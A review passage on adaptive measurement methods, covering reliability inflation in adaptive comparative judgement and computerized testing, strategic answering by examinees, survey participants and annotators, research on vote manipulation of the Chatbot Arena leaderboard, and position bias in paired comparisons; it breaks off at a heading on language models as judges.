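In *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, Vitello and Bramley (2017) had professional examiners compare 150 English essays from the GCSE, an exam that students in England take at 16. One group judged adaptively chosen pairs, then compared every possible pair among 20 of the essays, so the software had no pairs to choose. A separate group judged random pairs from all 150 essays. The numbers of judges and comparisons come from Hamilton and Tawn, who later reanalysed the data.

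| Comparisons | Essays | Judges | Comparisons per essay | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 150 | 18 | 14.4 | 0.97 |
| All against all | 20 | 17 | 17 | 0.82 |
| Random | 150 | 16 | 13.3 | 0.70 |

A reliability of 0.97 means that 3% of the variance in the scores is error. When nearly the same judges made all-against-all comparisons, the estimated error was 18% of the variance.

The adaptive study may still have been more reliable than the random one, since 0.82 is higher than 0.70, but the two studies used different judges. The scores from random pairs also correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks than the adaptive scores did, both for the same essays and for different ones.

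Hamilton and Tawn also point out that the standard deviation of the scores fell unexpectedly, from 4.65 for the adaptive data alone to 1.52 when Bramley and Vitello combined all three sets of comparisons. SSR fell as well, although more comparisons should make scores more reliable.

Digital Assess, the company that ran the ACJ software, found a similar problem. Kimbell reports that the company had two teams of judges rank the same essays for the International Baccalaureate, a school-leaving qualification. The SSR was 0.95, but the two sets of results correlated at only 0.64. If 95% of the variance in each had reflected differences that both teams recognized, the correlation would have been close to 0.95. In two earlier studies of mathematics work with the same software, the SSR was around 0.9 and the results from separate teams correlated at 0.86 and 0.87. The inflation can evidently be small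 when judges agree about what makes work good.

### Making the pairs less even

The software team accepted the criticism and changed the algorithm. Rangel-Smith and Lynch, whose 2018 study Kimbell summarizes, simulated 100 pieces of work over 40 rounds, varying the true spread of quality and the gap between paired pieces. SSR was too high in the first ten rounds under all conditions. After that, adaptive pairing could reach a given true reliability ten rounds sooner than random pairing if the spread was very wide, but if the spread was narrow, it inflated SSR and needed many more rounds before the figure was trustworthy.

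They recommended pairing pieces at least 1.5 to 2.5 logits apart instead of 0.67. They also recommended ignoring SSR until after 15 rounds with a gap of 1.5, or 12 with a gap of 2.5. In discussions with Kimbell in 2020, Bramley agreed that a gap of 1.5 was sensible and that 15 rounds would then remove the inflation. But Bramley considered a true standard deviation of about 1.9 realistic, far below the 6.6 that the study used for expert judges. The large savings depend on that wider spread, which the GCSE essays, at least, did not have.

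A wider gap also gives up most of the advantage of adapting. Suppose true quality follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1.9. A random pair then yields about 0.125 units of information on average, half the maximum of 0.25, so even perfect pairing could only halve the number of comparisons. A pair 0.67 logits apart yields 0.22. At 1.5 logits the figure is 0.15, a fifth more than a random pair, and at 2.5 it is only 0.07, which is worse than pairing at random. (These figures assume that the estimated gaps are accurate. If the scale is stretched, the true gaps are smaller and the comparisons more informative.)

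Bramley asked Kimbell whether adaptivity was worthwhile, given that random pairing gives a secure result with somewhat more judging. Kimbell answered that users can adjust how adaptive the pairing is, and should look for a setting that saves work without inflating reliability much. By the calculation above, settings that keep inflation low save little work.

### Correcting the estimates

Hamilton and Tawn propose keeping the efficient pairs and changing how analysts calculate the scores. Some adjustment is necessary in any case, because an essay that wins all its comparisons would otherwise get an infinite score. The most common adjustment in comparative judgement moves each essay's number of wins slightly towards half of its comparisons, so that 20 wins out of 20 count as 19.7. This works with random pairs, but when pairs are adaptive, strong essays mostly meet other strong essays and win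 only about half the time, so the adjustment barely affects them.

A better option, the α-adjustment, acts as if every essay had also won and lost a tiny fraction of a comparison against every other essay. This adds a weak link between essays that the software did not pair. In the four-essay example, the α-adjustment reduces the false lead from 0.69 to 0.61, while the common adjustment reduces it only to 0.66. Both adjustments are set to the strength that Hamilton and Tawn used in their simulations.

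Their simulations used 20 rounds of comparisons and 100 essays whose true quality had a standard deviation of 2. They tried three distributions of quality, with either random or Swiss pairing, and ran each combination 1,000 times. All four adjustments they tested worked well with random pairs. With Swiss pairs, every method put the best essays too high and the worst too low, but the α-adjustment had much less bias than the rest and came close to the true standard deviation. The GCSE essays gave a similar result. The table shows the standard deviation of the scores, which should not depend much on how the examiners' pairs were chosen.

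| Adjustment | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | All data combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60 | not available | 1.52 |
| Common adjustment | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| α-adjustment, strength 0.3 | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| α-adjustment, strength 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

For the adaptive pairs, only the strongest adjustment gives a spread consistent with the combined data, but that adjustment seems too strong for the random pairs. The right strength depends on how adaptive the schedule was and how much the essays differ, and an analyst may not know either of these.

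Hamilton and Tawn prefer to measure the bias by simulation and subtract it. The analyst treats the first set of estimates as the truth, simulates the whole assessment many times with the same pairing rule, and re-estimates the scores each time. If an essay first estimated at 2.0 averages 2.5 across the simulations, the estimated bias is 0.5 and the corrected score is 1.5. With 40 simulations per assessment, this removed nearly all of the bias, whichever adjustment they had started from.

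This correction requires knowing the exact pairing rule. Hamilton and Tawn could not apply it to the GCSE essays because the details of the pairing algorithm were unavailable. The evidence for it therefore comes only from simulated judges who follow the Bradley-Terry model. Real judges who disagree about what makes an essay good could cause errors that the correction would miss.

### Where the dispute stands

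Both sides now accept that the original algorithm could inflate SSR, but they still disagree about whether adaptive pairing is worth using. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) reports that the inflation has led many researchers to avoid adaptive pairing. No More Marking, the largest comparative judgement platform, stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme. RM Education acquired the Digital Assess algorithm and adopted the wider gaps. On its RM Compare product page, *Tackling Reliability in Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, the company credits Bramley's critique with strengthening the method and assures users that the results are now reliable.

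SSR can mislead even when pairs are chosen at random. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) notes that SSR may also be too high when judges apply different standards or when the pieces of work differ very little. It recommends about 41 comparisons per piece, though this depends partly on the number of pieces and how much they vary. Kinnear and colleagues reanalysed 101 datasets and found that ten comparisons per piece were generally enough. They also found that SSR was a reasonable stand-in for agreement between judges, but recommended raising the usual threshold for acceptable reliability from 0.7 to 0.8.

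In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), one of them from No More Marking, accept that adaptive selection can bias the estimates. Their method sometimes chooses a pair at random, which allows them to prove that the scores approach the true values as comparisons accumulate. In the four-essay example, A would occasionally be compared with B again, and A's false lead would gradually disappear. But the guarantee applies only in the long run, and most assessments stop after 10 to 20 comparisons per piece.

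They also replace SSR with a Bayesian measure that compares the spread of the scores with the remaining uncertainty about them. In their simulations, this measure rose as the rankings became more accurate. But it still comes from the fitted model, so it could be too high if the model's assumptions about the judges are wrong.

### Overconfidence in adaptive tests

Adaptive tests can also overstate their precision when testers estimate each item's discrimination from only a few hundred people's answers. A rule that favours the most discriminating items will then tend to pick those whose discrimination is overestimated. Testers call this capitalisation on chance, and it is another form of the winner's curse.

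Suppose a bank has 400 items, all with a true discrimination of 1, and the discrimination estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.15. The 20 items with the highest estimates will average about 1.31. Information grows with the square of discrimination, so a test of those 20 will seem as informative as one with 34 ordinary items. If the 20 items' difficulty matches the examinee's ability, the software will report a standard error of 0.34 when the real one is 0.45.

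Calibrating the items on more people reduces this problem, but it doesn't help if the model is slightly wrong. Benton (2021), in *Item response theory, computer adaptive testing and the risk of self-deception*, notes that most claims about the efficiency of adaptive tests come from item response models or from simulations that assume those models are correct. One commonly cited estimate is that an adaptive test needs 60% as many items as a paper test, and other estimates are 50%.

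In 2018, Benton had already studied the effect of giving more weight to better items in more than 500 exams. This raised the average reliability from about 0.88 to 0.89, as much as one would expect from making the exams 10% longer, but the new scores were no better at predicting students' other results.

In the 2021 study, Benton applied the same check to adaptive testing, using 159 real GCSE, A Level and equivalent exams. At least 5,000 students had taken each exam, which made capitalisation on chance unlikely. The students had answered every question on paper, so Benton could imitate an adaptive test by selecting questions for each student one at a time and looking up the recorded answers. Each adaptive test kept half of the original marks. Benton compared these tests with fixed half-length tests, which used either the most informative questions according to the model or random ones. For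 the outside check, Benton correlated students' scores on each half-length test with their performance in all their other exams that session.

The last two columns of the table convert the results into test length. A figure of 69%, for example, means the half-length test did as well as a random 69% of the original exam.

| Test | Reliability from the model | Correlation with other exams | Equivalent length by reliability | Equivalent length by correlation |
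|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full exam | 0.88 | 0.806 | 100% | 100% |
| Adaptive, using difficulty and discrimination | 0.853 | 0.785 | 81% | 69% |
| Fixed, using difficulty and discrimination | 0.835 | 0.782 | 71% | 66% |
| Adaptive, using difficulty only | 0.829 | 0.777 | 65% | 62% |
| Fixed, using difficulty only | 0.814 | 0.776 | 59% | 60% |
| Fixed, random questions | 0.79 | 0.761 | 51% | 50% |

The better adaptive test was equivalent to 10 percentage points more of the exam than the corresponding fixed test when judged by reliability, but only 3 points more when judged by correlation with other exams. The advantage almost vanished with the simpler model, which uses only question difficulty. Most of the real improvement came from choosing good questions, which is also possible in a fixed test.

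In theory, if shortening an exam only adds random error, its correlation with other results should fall in proportion to the square root of its reliability. The adaptive test's correlation should have dropped from 0.806 to 0.794, but it dropped to 0.785. When Benton repeated the exercise with simulated students who followed the model exactly, the results were much closer to the theory. The model must therefore have fitted the real students imperfectly, even though standard checks had shown almost no problems. For example, 152 of the 159 exams met the usual standard on one common measure of fit.

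Benton suggests that selecting certain questions may slightly change what a test measures. If a biology exam's most discriminating questions are mostly about genetics, a test that favours them will measure genetics more consistently but cover less of the rest of biology. The model's reliability estimate rises with the added consistency but does not account for the lost coverage.

The study probably understates what a purpose-built adaptive test could achieve. The exams had a median of 32 questions, so the software had few to choose from, while a real item bank may have hundreds. Performance in other subjects is also an imperfect guide to ability in biology. Benton did find that the adaptive test using both difficulty and discrimination predicted other results slightly better on average than any of the fixed tests, but called the differences small in practical terms. The results give more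 reason to doubt the size of the claimed savings than to avoid adaptive tests.

### Checking with data the design did not choose

In both fields, the inflated figures came from using the same model to help choose the questions and to estimate how well that choice had worked. Anyone using an adaptive design should therefore check its precision against data that were not selected adaptively. For ratings of language models based on adaptively sampled votes, this data can come from votes on a reserved set of randomly chosen pairs.

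The check can require fairly few judgements. The all-against-all comparison of 20 GCSE essays took 170, compared with 1,080 in the adaptive study, and still exposed the problem. However, it used almost the same judges, so it could not show whether other examiners would have agreed with them. The International Baccalaureate study did test that, but it required a second full round of judging.

A common shortcut for estimating reliability is to split the judges into two groups after collecting the data and correlate their scores. This works for random pairs, although it underestimates reliability because each group has only half the data. With adaptive pairs, the two halves are not independent, because each group's choices helped determine which pairs the other group saw. Scores from one half also leave out some of the choices that helped determine its pairs, which violates one of Danaf and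 colleagues' conditions for consistent estimates. To avoid these problems, the two groups need to work separately from the start.

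## Respondents who answer strategically

The respondents in the last two sections made mistakes, but they tried to answer honestly. Other respondents have reasons to answer dishonestly. An examinee may want a higher score than they deserve, a participant in a paid experiment may want the later questions to offer more money, and someone voting on language models may want their favourite model to win.

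In an adaptive design, examinees' and participants' answers affect what they see next, which gives them an opportunity to answer strategically that fixed questionnaires don't. Voters can distort a pooled result whether or not the questions adapt.

### Failing on purpose

An adaptive test usually gives an easier item after a wrong answer. If examinees can change earlier answers, they could get every item wrong on purpose, receive easy items, and correct them all at the end. Testers call this the Wainer strategy, after Howard Wainer, who described it in 1993.

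This may not work, because the scoring accounts for the items' difficulty. Suppose an examinee with an ability of 2 gets 30 Rasch items with a difficulty of −2. The chance of answering all 30 correctly is 58%. With a perfect score, the maximum likelihood estimate would be infinite, so the test has to substitute a top score, such as 3.5, and the examinee gains a lot. But a single mistake lowers the estimate to 1.37, well below the true ability. A Bayesian estimate with a standard normal prior would be 1.19 even with no mistakes.

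In *Can Examinees Use a Review Option to Obtain Positively Biased Ability Estimates*, Vispoel, Rocklin and colleagues (1999) also found that the strategy raised some scores and lowered others, in both simulated and live tests. The effect depended partly on the scoring method, the examinee's true ability and how well the examinee carried out the strategy.

Researchers disagree about who gains by deliberately answering items wrong and then correcting them. Gershon and Bergstrom (1995), in *CAT and Test-Wiseness*, considered examinees who do this on all 30 items of a test. Able examinees always lost, because even a perfect score on easy items did not give them a high ability estimate, and weaker ones gained at most 0.2 logits. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of Algorithms that Allow Item Review in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, found in a simulation that able examinees tended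 to gain and weaker ones to lose. The results probably differ because Cui and colleagues assigned every perfect score an ability of 3.5, however easy the items were.

In a simulation, 10,000 examinees took a 30-item test from a bank of more than 1,000 items. The table shows the results when everyone used the Wainer strategy as far as the review rules allowed.

| Answers that examinees could change | Correlation with true ability | Typical error | Average gain |
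|---|---|---|---|
| None (everyone honest) | 0.98 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| All | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Up to five, at the end | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Any within the current block of 15 | 0.94 | 0.36 | −0.01 |
| Any within the current block of 10 | 0.96 | 0.28 | −0.01 |
| Any within the current block of 5 | 0.97 | 0.23 | 0.00 |

With unrestricted review, the average gain was small, but the typical error was four times as large as in an honest test. Examinees who first answered at random, rather than wrongly on purpose, still gained 0.21 on average. In a real test, guessing would also be faster because they would not have to work out which answers to avoid.

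Limiting review to blocks of items solves most of the problem. Examinees can change any answer in the current block but cannot return to an earlier one, so they must correct their answers before the test has become very easy. With blocks of five items, the scores were almost as accurate as when examinees answered honestly and could not review.

Multistage tests such as the GRE are even safer because they adapt only between sections, whereas the simulated test also adapted within each block. If an examinee corrects a wrong answer before the section ends, it has no effect on which items come next. An examinee could fail the first section on purpose to get an easier second one, but those wrong answers would count toward the score.

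A test can also ban review, but Cui and colleagues cite research showing that examinees dislike this and become more anxious, and that letting them fix careless mistakes can make scores more accurate. Wang, Fellouris and Chang (2015), in *Sequential Design for Computerized Adaptive Testing that Allows for Response Revision*, propose a test in which examinees can revise answers at any time. The scoring uses both the original and the revised answers, so a deliberate mistake still counts against the examinee. Wang and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true ability as the test gets longer, but they assume that first answers follow the item response model, which is not true of deliberately wrong answers.

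### Using the next item as a clue

In the subtler Kingsbury strategy, an examinee who notices that the next item is easier concludes that the last answer was probably wrong and goes back to change it. Restricting review to the current block prevents this only for the last item in each block.

Examinees gain little from this strategy, however. Learning that one of five options is wrong raises the chance of guessing correctly from 20% to 25%. In the simulation by Cui and colleagues, the strategy raised scores by 0.05 on average under every review rule. They assumed that examinees could always tell when the next item was easier by at least 0.5. Real people find this difficult, especially late in a test, when one item is usually about as hard as the next. Vispoel, Clough and Bleiler (2005), in *A Closer Look at Using Judgments of Item Difficulty to Change Answers*, compared six versions of the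 strategy with ordinary review. None of the six raised scores on average, and examinees did best with ordinary review.

### Memorizing the questions

Test takers can damage an adaptive test by memorizing its questions, even if they give no wrong answers. In 1994, Kaplan, a test-preparation company, sent about 20 employees to take the new computerized GRE once each and remember as many questions as they could. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994), they collected 70% to 80% of the questions. Kaplan gave its findings to the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which ran the exam, and said it had not distributed the questions to anyone else.

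ETS gave the paper GRE only four times a year, with different questions each time. The computerized version was available almost every day and reused its questions. ETS had expected adaptation to make memorizing pointless, since examinees would see different questions. It suspended the computerized test for the last week of December and changed the software so that fewer examinees would see each question. ETS also sued Kaplan for copying the questions. *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* (Viadero, 1998) reports that Kaplan paid $150,000 and agreed not to copy questions again. The judge nevertheless found that some questions had come up often enough to make cheating possible.

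ETS's solution is exposure control. An item's exposure rate is the share of examinees who see it, and a programme can cap this rate or choose at random among several good items. Cui and colleagues did both in their simulation, picking each item at random from the 25 most informative and capping exposure rates at 20%.

Capping how often each item appears will not by itself stop an organized group from collecting items. If a 30-item test uses a bank of 500 items evenly, each examinee sees 6% of the bank, and 20 examinees with perfect memories would together collect about 71% of it. Doubling the bank to 1,000 items reduces that to 46%. Under a cap on average exposure, an item that only 10% of all examinees see may still be shown to everyone in the strongest tenth. Programmes therefore also need large banks and frequent item replacement.

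Exposure control reduces precision by an amount that depends on what replaces the best item. If the replacement differs only in difficulty and is half a unit away from the examinee's ability, it yields just 6% less information. If an item with a discrimination of 1 replaces one with a discrimination of 1.5, the loss is much larger, at more than half of the information. Part of that loss may not be real, because items with the highest estimated discriminations tend to be overestimated. TAPAS limits the loss of precision by choosing at random only among the more informative pairs.

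### Paying people to answer honestly

Unlike test takers, respondents in a market survey have no score to raise. The usual worry is that they have no reason to think carefully, because choosing one laptop over another has no consequences for them. Incentive alignment gives them a reason by making their answers affect a real reward.

In the simplest version, the researcher picks one of the respondent's choices at random and carries it out. A respondent who chose a 9-euro pizza over an 11-euro one gets that pizza and pays for it out of a fixed allowance. In a fixed questionnaire, respondents do best by answering honestly, because any choice might be carried out and no answer affects the other questions. Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues list earlier comparisons in which this kind of reward usually helped. For example, Ding and others (2005) correctly predicted 48% of people's choices of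 Chinese dinner with real rewards and 26% without.

When the researcher cannot supply every product in the survey, the reward can depend on estimated part-worths instead. In one version, respondents know that there is a list of possible prizes but not what is on it, and they receive the product on the list that their part-worths rank highest. The researcher needs as few as two real products. However, respondents can't see how their answers lead to the prize, so they may answer less carefully.

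Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues were the first to evaluate incentive alignment together with adaptive questions. Each of the 278 participants in their pizza study received a restaurant voucher for one menu, plus whatever was left of 15 euros in cash. In two of the three groups, a virtual coin toss decided whether the menu came from the conjoint survey or from a later choice among 16 menus. When it came from the survey, participants who took the ordinary choice-based conjoint received their choice from one of its 17 questions, picked at random, and those who took ACBC received the winner of the final tournament. The third group answered a hypothetical ACBC survey and always received their later choice.

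Real rewards raised ACBC's accuracy in predicting later choices by 16 percentage points for pizza menus and 13 points for PlayStation bundles. Combining ACBC with real rewards worked best but also took the longest and cost the most. ACBC without rewards predicted about as well overall as CBC with them.

Incentives seem to have worked mainly by increasing effort. Participants spent longer on their decisions when the reward was real, although their preferences did not necessarily become more consistent. The extra time suggests that respondents to hypothetical surveys had mostly been hurrying rather than lying, since people who had been lying would have no obvious reason to slow down.

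### When an untruthful answer brings better options

When questions adapt to earlier answers, honest answers are no longer guaranteed to earn a participant the most. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (Echenique and Prasad, 2019) gives an example in which a participant earns more by lying. Suppose the participant thinks there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, and an experimenter measures this belief with two questions. The first offers a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it stays dry. The second doubles the relative price of whichever bet the participant chose, to find out how strong the belief is.

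| First choice | Second question | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| Rain (honest) | 75 cents if it rains, or 1.50 dollars if dry | 61 cents |
| Dry (a lie) | 1.50 dollars if it rains, or 75 cents if dry | 68 cents |

The averages assume that the experimenter pays out one of the two questions at random and that the participant chooses the rain bet in the second. A participant who lies gives up a good bet in the first question to get a much better one in the second. The lie also ruins the measurement, because the experimenter would conclude that the participant thinks dry weather is between one and two times as likely as rain.

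The same problem affects the price list, one of the most common ways to measure attitudes to risk. The experimenter offers a choice between a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of winning a dollar and a sure amount that rises from 10 cents in steps of 10 cents. Suppose the participant thinks the ticket is worth 50 cents. A fixed list asks about every amount, while an adaptive list stops once the participant takes the sure amount. The experimenter then pays out the participant's choice in one of the questions asked so far.

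An honest participant takes the money at 50 cents and ends up with something worth 50 cents whichever question counts. A participant who holds out until the offer reaches 70 cents has a one-in-seven chance of getting 70 cents and otherwise gets the ticket, worth 50 cents, for an average of 53 cents. Holding out for a dollar gives the highest average, 55 cents.

If everyone exaggerates in a predictable way, the experimenter can infer the true value from the reported one. Echenique and Prasad show that this is possible under certain assumptions, since people who value the ticket more will hold out for longer. The method fails in the 10-cent example because their utility formula implies that a cautious person who values the ticket at only 30 cents should also hold out until a dollar, so the experimenter could not distinguish the two. The correction would also distort any honest answers.

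ACBC could be vulnerable as well. In the tournament, a participant who always chooses the better product will end up with the best one available. But earlier stages decide which products enter, so someone who merely likes a brand could call it a must-have in order to see more of its products. Participants could realistically have done this, because Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues told them that the stages were connected. If many had, however, real rewards would probably have made the predictions worse, not better.

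### How experimenters can remove the motive

One solution is to make the payment independent of the adaptive path. *The Theory of Incentive Compatible Experiments* (Healy, 2026) gives an example where the payment does depend on the path. The experimenter asks for the best of three prizes, then for the better of the remaining two, and pays out one of the choices. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C can answer honestly by choosing A and then B, or lie by choosing B and then A. Both ways give the same two prizes, so honesty has no advantage if each choice is equally likely to be paid. If the second choice is more likely to be paid, lying is better.

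Healy suggests paying participants as if they had answered a fixed questionnaire. The experimenter could draw two of the three prizes at random and award the one the participant ranked higher. A lie could then only lead to a worse prize. The interview stays short, because two answers are enough to work out the participant's choice from any pair.

*Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences*, by Toubia, Johnson and colleagues, describes similar remedies for longer surveys. The experimenter can select the question that will determine the payment before the interview begins, without revealing it, and add it at the end if the software never asks it. Participants then gain nothing by trying to influence which other questions they are asked. Alternatively, the experimenter can infer their answer to that question from their estimated preferences, but the payment then depends on how accurate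 the estimates are.

Echenique and Prasad also redesign the questioning. The experimenter can search the price list by repeatedly halving the range, using a suitable payment rule that depends only on the participant's final decision, so that participants have no reason to lie. This finds the ticket's value to within a cent in about seven questions, compared with up to 100 when going through the list a cent at a time.

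The number of extra questions needed to discourage lying depends on what the experimenter wants to learn. For beliefs about uncertain events, Echenique and Prasad found a method that limits the possible gain from lying to any chosen amount and needs only slightly more questions than the fastest methods that respondents can manipulate. For preferences in general, their guarantee relies on an exhaustive search, and the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of quantities to be measured.

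### Whether participants actually do it

Examples of how steering could work are much more common than evidence that respondents do it. The DEEP method of Toubia and colleagues measures attitudes to risk or delay by adaptively choosing pairs of gambles or payments for respondents to compare. In their online study, one participant in 100 was to receive the outcome of one randomly selected answer. In principle this rewards steering, but they suggest the problem may be "more theoretical than empirical", particularly if participants do not know how the software chooses the questions.

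Their own design makes that plausible. The risk survey had 16 questions, which the software chose using a table with 65,535 rows. To benefit from a false answer, a participant would have had to predict how it would change the later gambles, all for a 1% chance of being paid. Some people do take such surveys very seriously, though. In a later study using DEEP, some MBA students took much longer than everyone else, apparently because they were calculating expected values, but that is much easier than working out how the software selects questions.

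Respondents would notice a simpler rule more easily. Imai and Camerer (2016), in *Estimating Time Preferences from Budget Set Choices Using Optimal Adaptive Design*, asked people to divide money between an earlier and a later date. Their software, a version of a method called DOSE, changed the exchange rate between the dates after each answer, and participants often switched from taking everything at one date to taking everything at the other. As with the bets on rain, an attentive participant might learn that choosing later payments makes them more expensive in the next question. Imai and Camerer accept that participants could in theory steer the questions, but report several types of evidence that participants were not doing so.

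*Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* provides more indirect evidence. It reports that in a representative survey of 2,000 Americans with real payments, DOSE's estimates were more accurate and more stable over time than those from established methods. If many respondents had answered strategically to steer the questions, DOSE's estimates would probably have been worse, although people who lied in the same way each time could still produce stable estimates.

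Personalized questions make the adaptive rule harder to work out, but they are also why a participant can gain from a false answer. Fidanoski and Johnson (2023), in *A z-Tree implementation of the Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences [DEEP] method*, therefore overstate the case when they argue that adaptive methods remove the possibility of strategic behaviour because each participant gets personalized questions. Keeping the rule secret is a weak defence in experimental economics, where researchers are supposed to tell participants as much as possible about the design.

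Steering has been proven possible in adaptive preference experiments, but no case has been well documented yet. In *Incentives and Payment Mechanisms in Preference Elicitation*, Drichoutis, Palma and Feldman (2024) observe that research on payment rules is mostly theoretical, despite overwhelming evidence that people violate the theory. An experimenter can test for steering directly by randomly assigning people to a payment rule that is vulnerable to it or one that isn't, and comparing the two groups' answers to the same first question.

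### Annotators who exaggerate

An annotator who cares how a language model behaves has a different motive. Suppose ten annotators each judge the same number of pairs, each containing a short and a long answer. Nine choose the short answer half the time, and the tenth, who slightly prefers short answers, would choose the short one 60% of the time if answering honestly. The pooled share for short answers is then 51%, and a Bradley-Terry model scores them 0.04 higher than long ones. If the tenth annotator always chooses the short answer, the share rises to 55% and the score difference to 0.20, which makes the reward model's preference for short answers five times as strong.

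Respondents can answer strategically even when the questions are not adaptive and there is no rating scale. Annotators who can only choose between two outputs can still exaggerate by acting as though a mild preference were absolute.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a formal definition of a training method that does not reward this. Let $J_i$ measure how good the resulting model is by annotator $i$'s own standards. The method is strategyproof if, whatever the other annotators do and whatever false preferences annotator $i$ might act on,

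$$E[J_i(\text{model from honest labels})] \ge E[J_i(\text{model from false labels})]$$

A weaker version allows annotators to gain at most a small amount $\varepsilon$ by lying. The averages are over the randomness in the labels. The definition covers annotators who decide in advance to act as if they had different preferences, as the tenth annotator did. It excludes people who change individual labels afterward, because some of them might only be correcting random errors.

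Making a method strategyproof can mean ignoring some of what annotators care about. Suppose that three annotators want answers of 100 words and two want 400. The average is 220 words, but if a developer trains for the average, either of the two could raise it to 400 by claiming to want 1,300. The median is 100 words, and no single annotator can bring it closer to what they want by lying. But the median doesn't take into account how much longer the other two want answers to be. If each annotator's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from the length they want, total dissatisfaction is 67% higher at the median than at the average.

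Language models also have many features besides length, which makes the problem harder. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that with three or more possible outcomes and no limits on what people may prefer, every deterministic voting rule either can be manipulated, excludes some outcomes or gives one voter all the power. Developers can avoid this only by assuming something about annotators' preferences, using randomness or accepting a small incentive to lie. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also assumes that annotators have the same preferences as the population the model should serve, so its definition does not ensure a good result if they are unrepresentative.

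### Votes on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks models by having visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A high rank is good publicity, so developers and their supporters have a reason to influence it, and they know how votes affect it.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) measured how many votes this would take, using about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models instead of the live site. A few hundred new votes, around 1% of the number the average model had received, were enough to improve a model's rank. So few votes can matter because neighbouring models in the ranking often have almost equal scores. The paper also tested several defences and concluded that the site needed stronger ones.

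*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) also found the rankings susceptible. The researchers informed Chatbot Arena in August 2024 and worked with its team on defences. Both studies were simulations, so they show what a determined group could have done at the time, not how much manipulation took place. Even so, strategic answers are a more realistic threat to preference data here than in any other setting, because many people have the motive and the necessary knowledge, and anyone can take part.

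### What paid annotators have to gain

Most paid annotators have little reason to answer strategically. They are usually paid for their time or for each label, regardless of what the model later does. They rarely know how the developer will combine the labels, and one person among hundreds has little influence. Some may still care about the result, especially when the outputs concern politics or religion, and each member of a small specialist team has more influence. But for routine work, saving effort is a much stronger motive than changing the model.

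Respondents can also distort an adaptive design by trying to save effort. Suppose the software asks for a written explanation whenever an annotator marks two outputs as nearly equal. Annotators paid by the label will soon learn to report a clear preference, and the data will contain fewer close calls than it should. In effect, they are steering later questions to reduce their work rather than to win better prizes, and they can learn to do this from experience without knowing anything about the selection algorithm.

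Bonuses for agreeing with the majority can also cause problems, because they reward annotators for giving the answer they expect from others, even if they disagree with it. This encourages care on questions with a right answer, such as which calculation contains a mistake. On questions of taste, it hides differences between people that the developer may want to measure. Paying for correct answers to a few hidden test questions avoids this if those questions have clear answers, but it only rewards care on comparisons that look like they might be tests.

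## Effects of position and order

The position of options within a question and the order of questions can affect even honest and careful answers. A shopper comparing pairs of laptops may favour whichever is on the left. The shopper may also judge the tenth pair differently from the first, because of tiredness or the nine pairs before it. Swapping the options' positions largely corrects the position effect, but the order effect is harder to correct, especially when the questions are adaptive.

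### Which option people see first

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a seven-country conjoint survey in which respondents chose between two proposals for regulating AI. They picked the first proposal in 55.8% of 128,151 pairs. If the pairs were evenly matched, an advantage of 0.23 logits for the first proposal would produce roughly this share. Biases of this size are common in paired conjoint surveys.

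Position also affects choices from longer lists. Campbell and Erdem (2015), in *Position Bias in Best-Worst Scaling Surveys*, asked 616 people in Britain to pick, from lists of five institutions, the ones they trusted most and least to inform them about nanotechnology in food. Each institution appeared about equally often in every slot, so each slot should have received 20% of the "most trusted" choices. The top slot received 23% and the bottom one 18%. The effect on "least trusted" choices was weaker.

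Campbell and Erdem then fitted a model that allowed for different kinds of respondent. It put 53% of respondents in a group that considered only the institutions, 19% in a group also influenced by position, and 27% in a group that ignored the institutions altogether. People in the last group answered almost at random, with a slight preference for the top line, which the model gave them a 27% chance of choosing. Their answers diluted the results. The Food Standards Agency was about 18 times as trusted as newspapers among respondents who paid attention to the institutions, but only about seven times as trusted in a model that treated everyone alike.

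Annotators who compare texts seem to have less position bias. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), where the order was random, people preferred the second response almost exactly half the time. *PARIKSHA* (2024) repeated 10% of its comparisons with the options in reverse order, and people gave consistent answers more than 90% of the time on average.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found that annotators preferred the second response slightly more often than the first (41.6% of tasks versus 36.5%). The rest were ties after averaging. The second response may have come from stronger models more often. Annotators also rated it as the more helpful response more often, but position could have influenced those ratings too. Showing the same pairs in the opposite order would reveal whether position caused the imbalance.

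An average near 50% can also hide individual annotators with strong biases. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) examined 8,000 judgements by 346 crowd workers about which of two texts was harder to read, and flagged six workers as biased. One chose the left text 19 times out of 22, and another chose the right text 22 times out of 29. Together the six chose left 63 times and right 52 times, which looks nearly balanced. (One of the six had made only five comparisons, all for the left. An unbiased worker would choose the same side five times in a row about 6% of the time.)

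### Language models as judges

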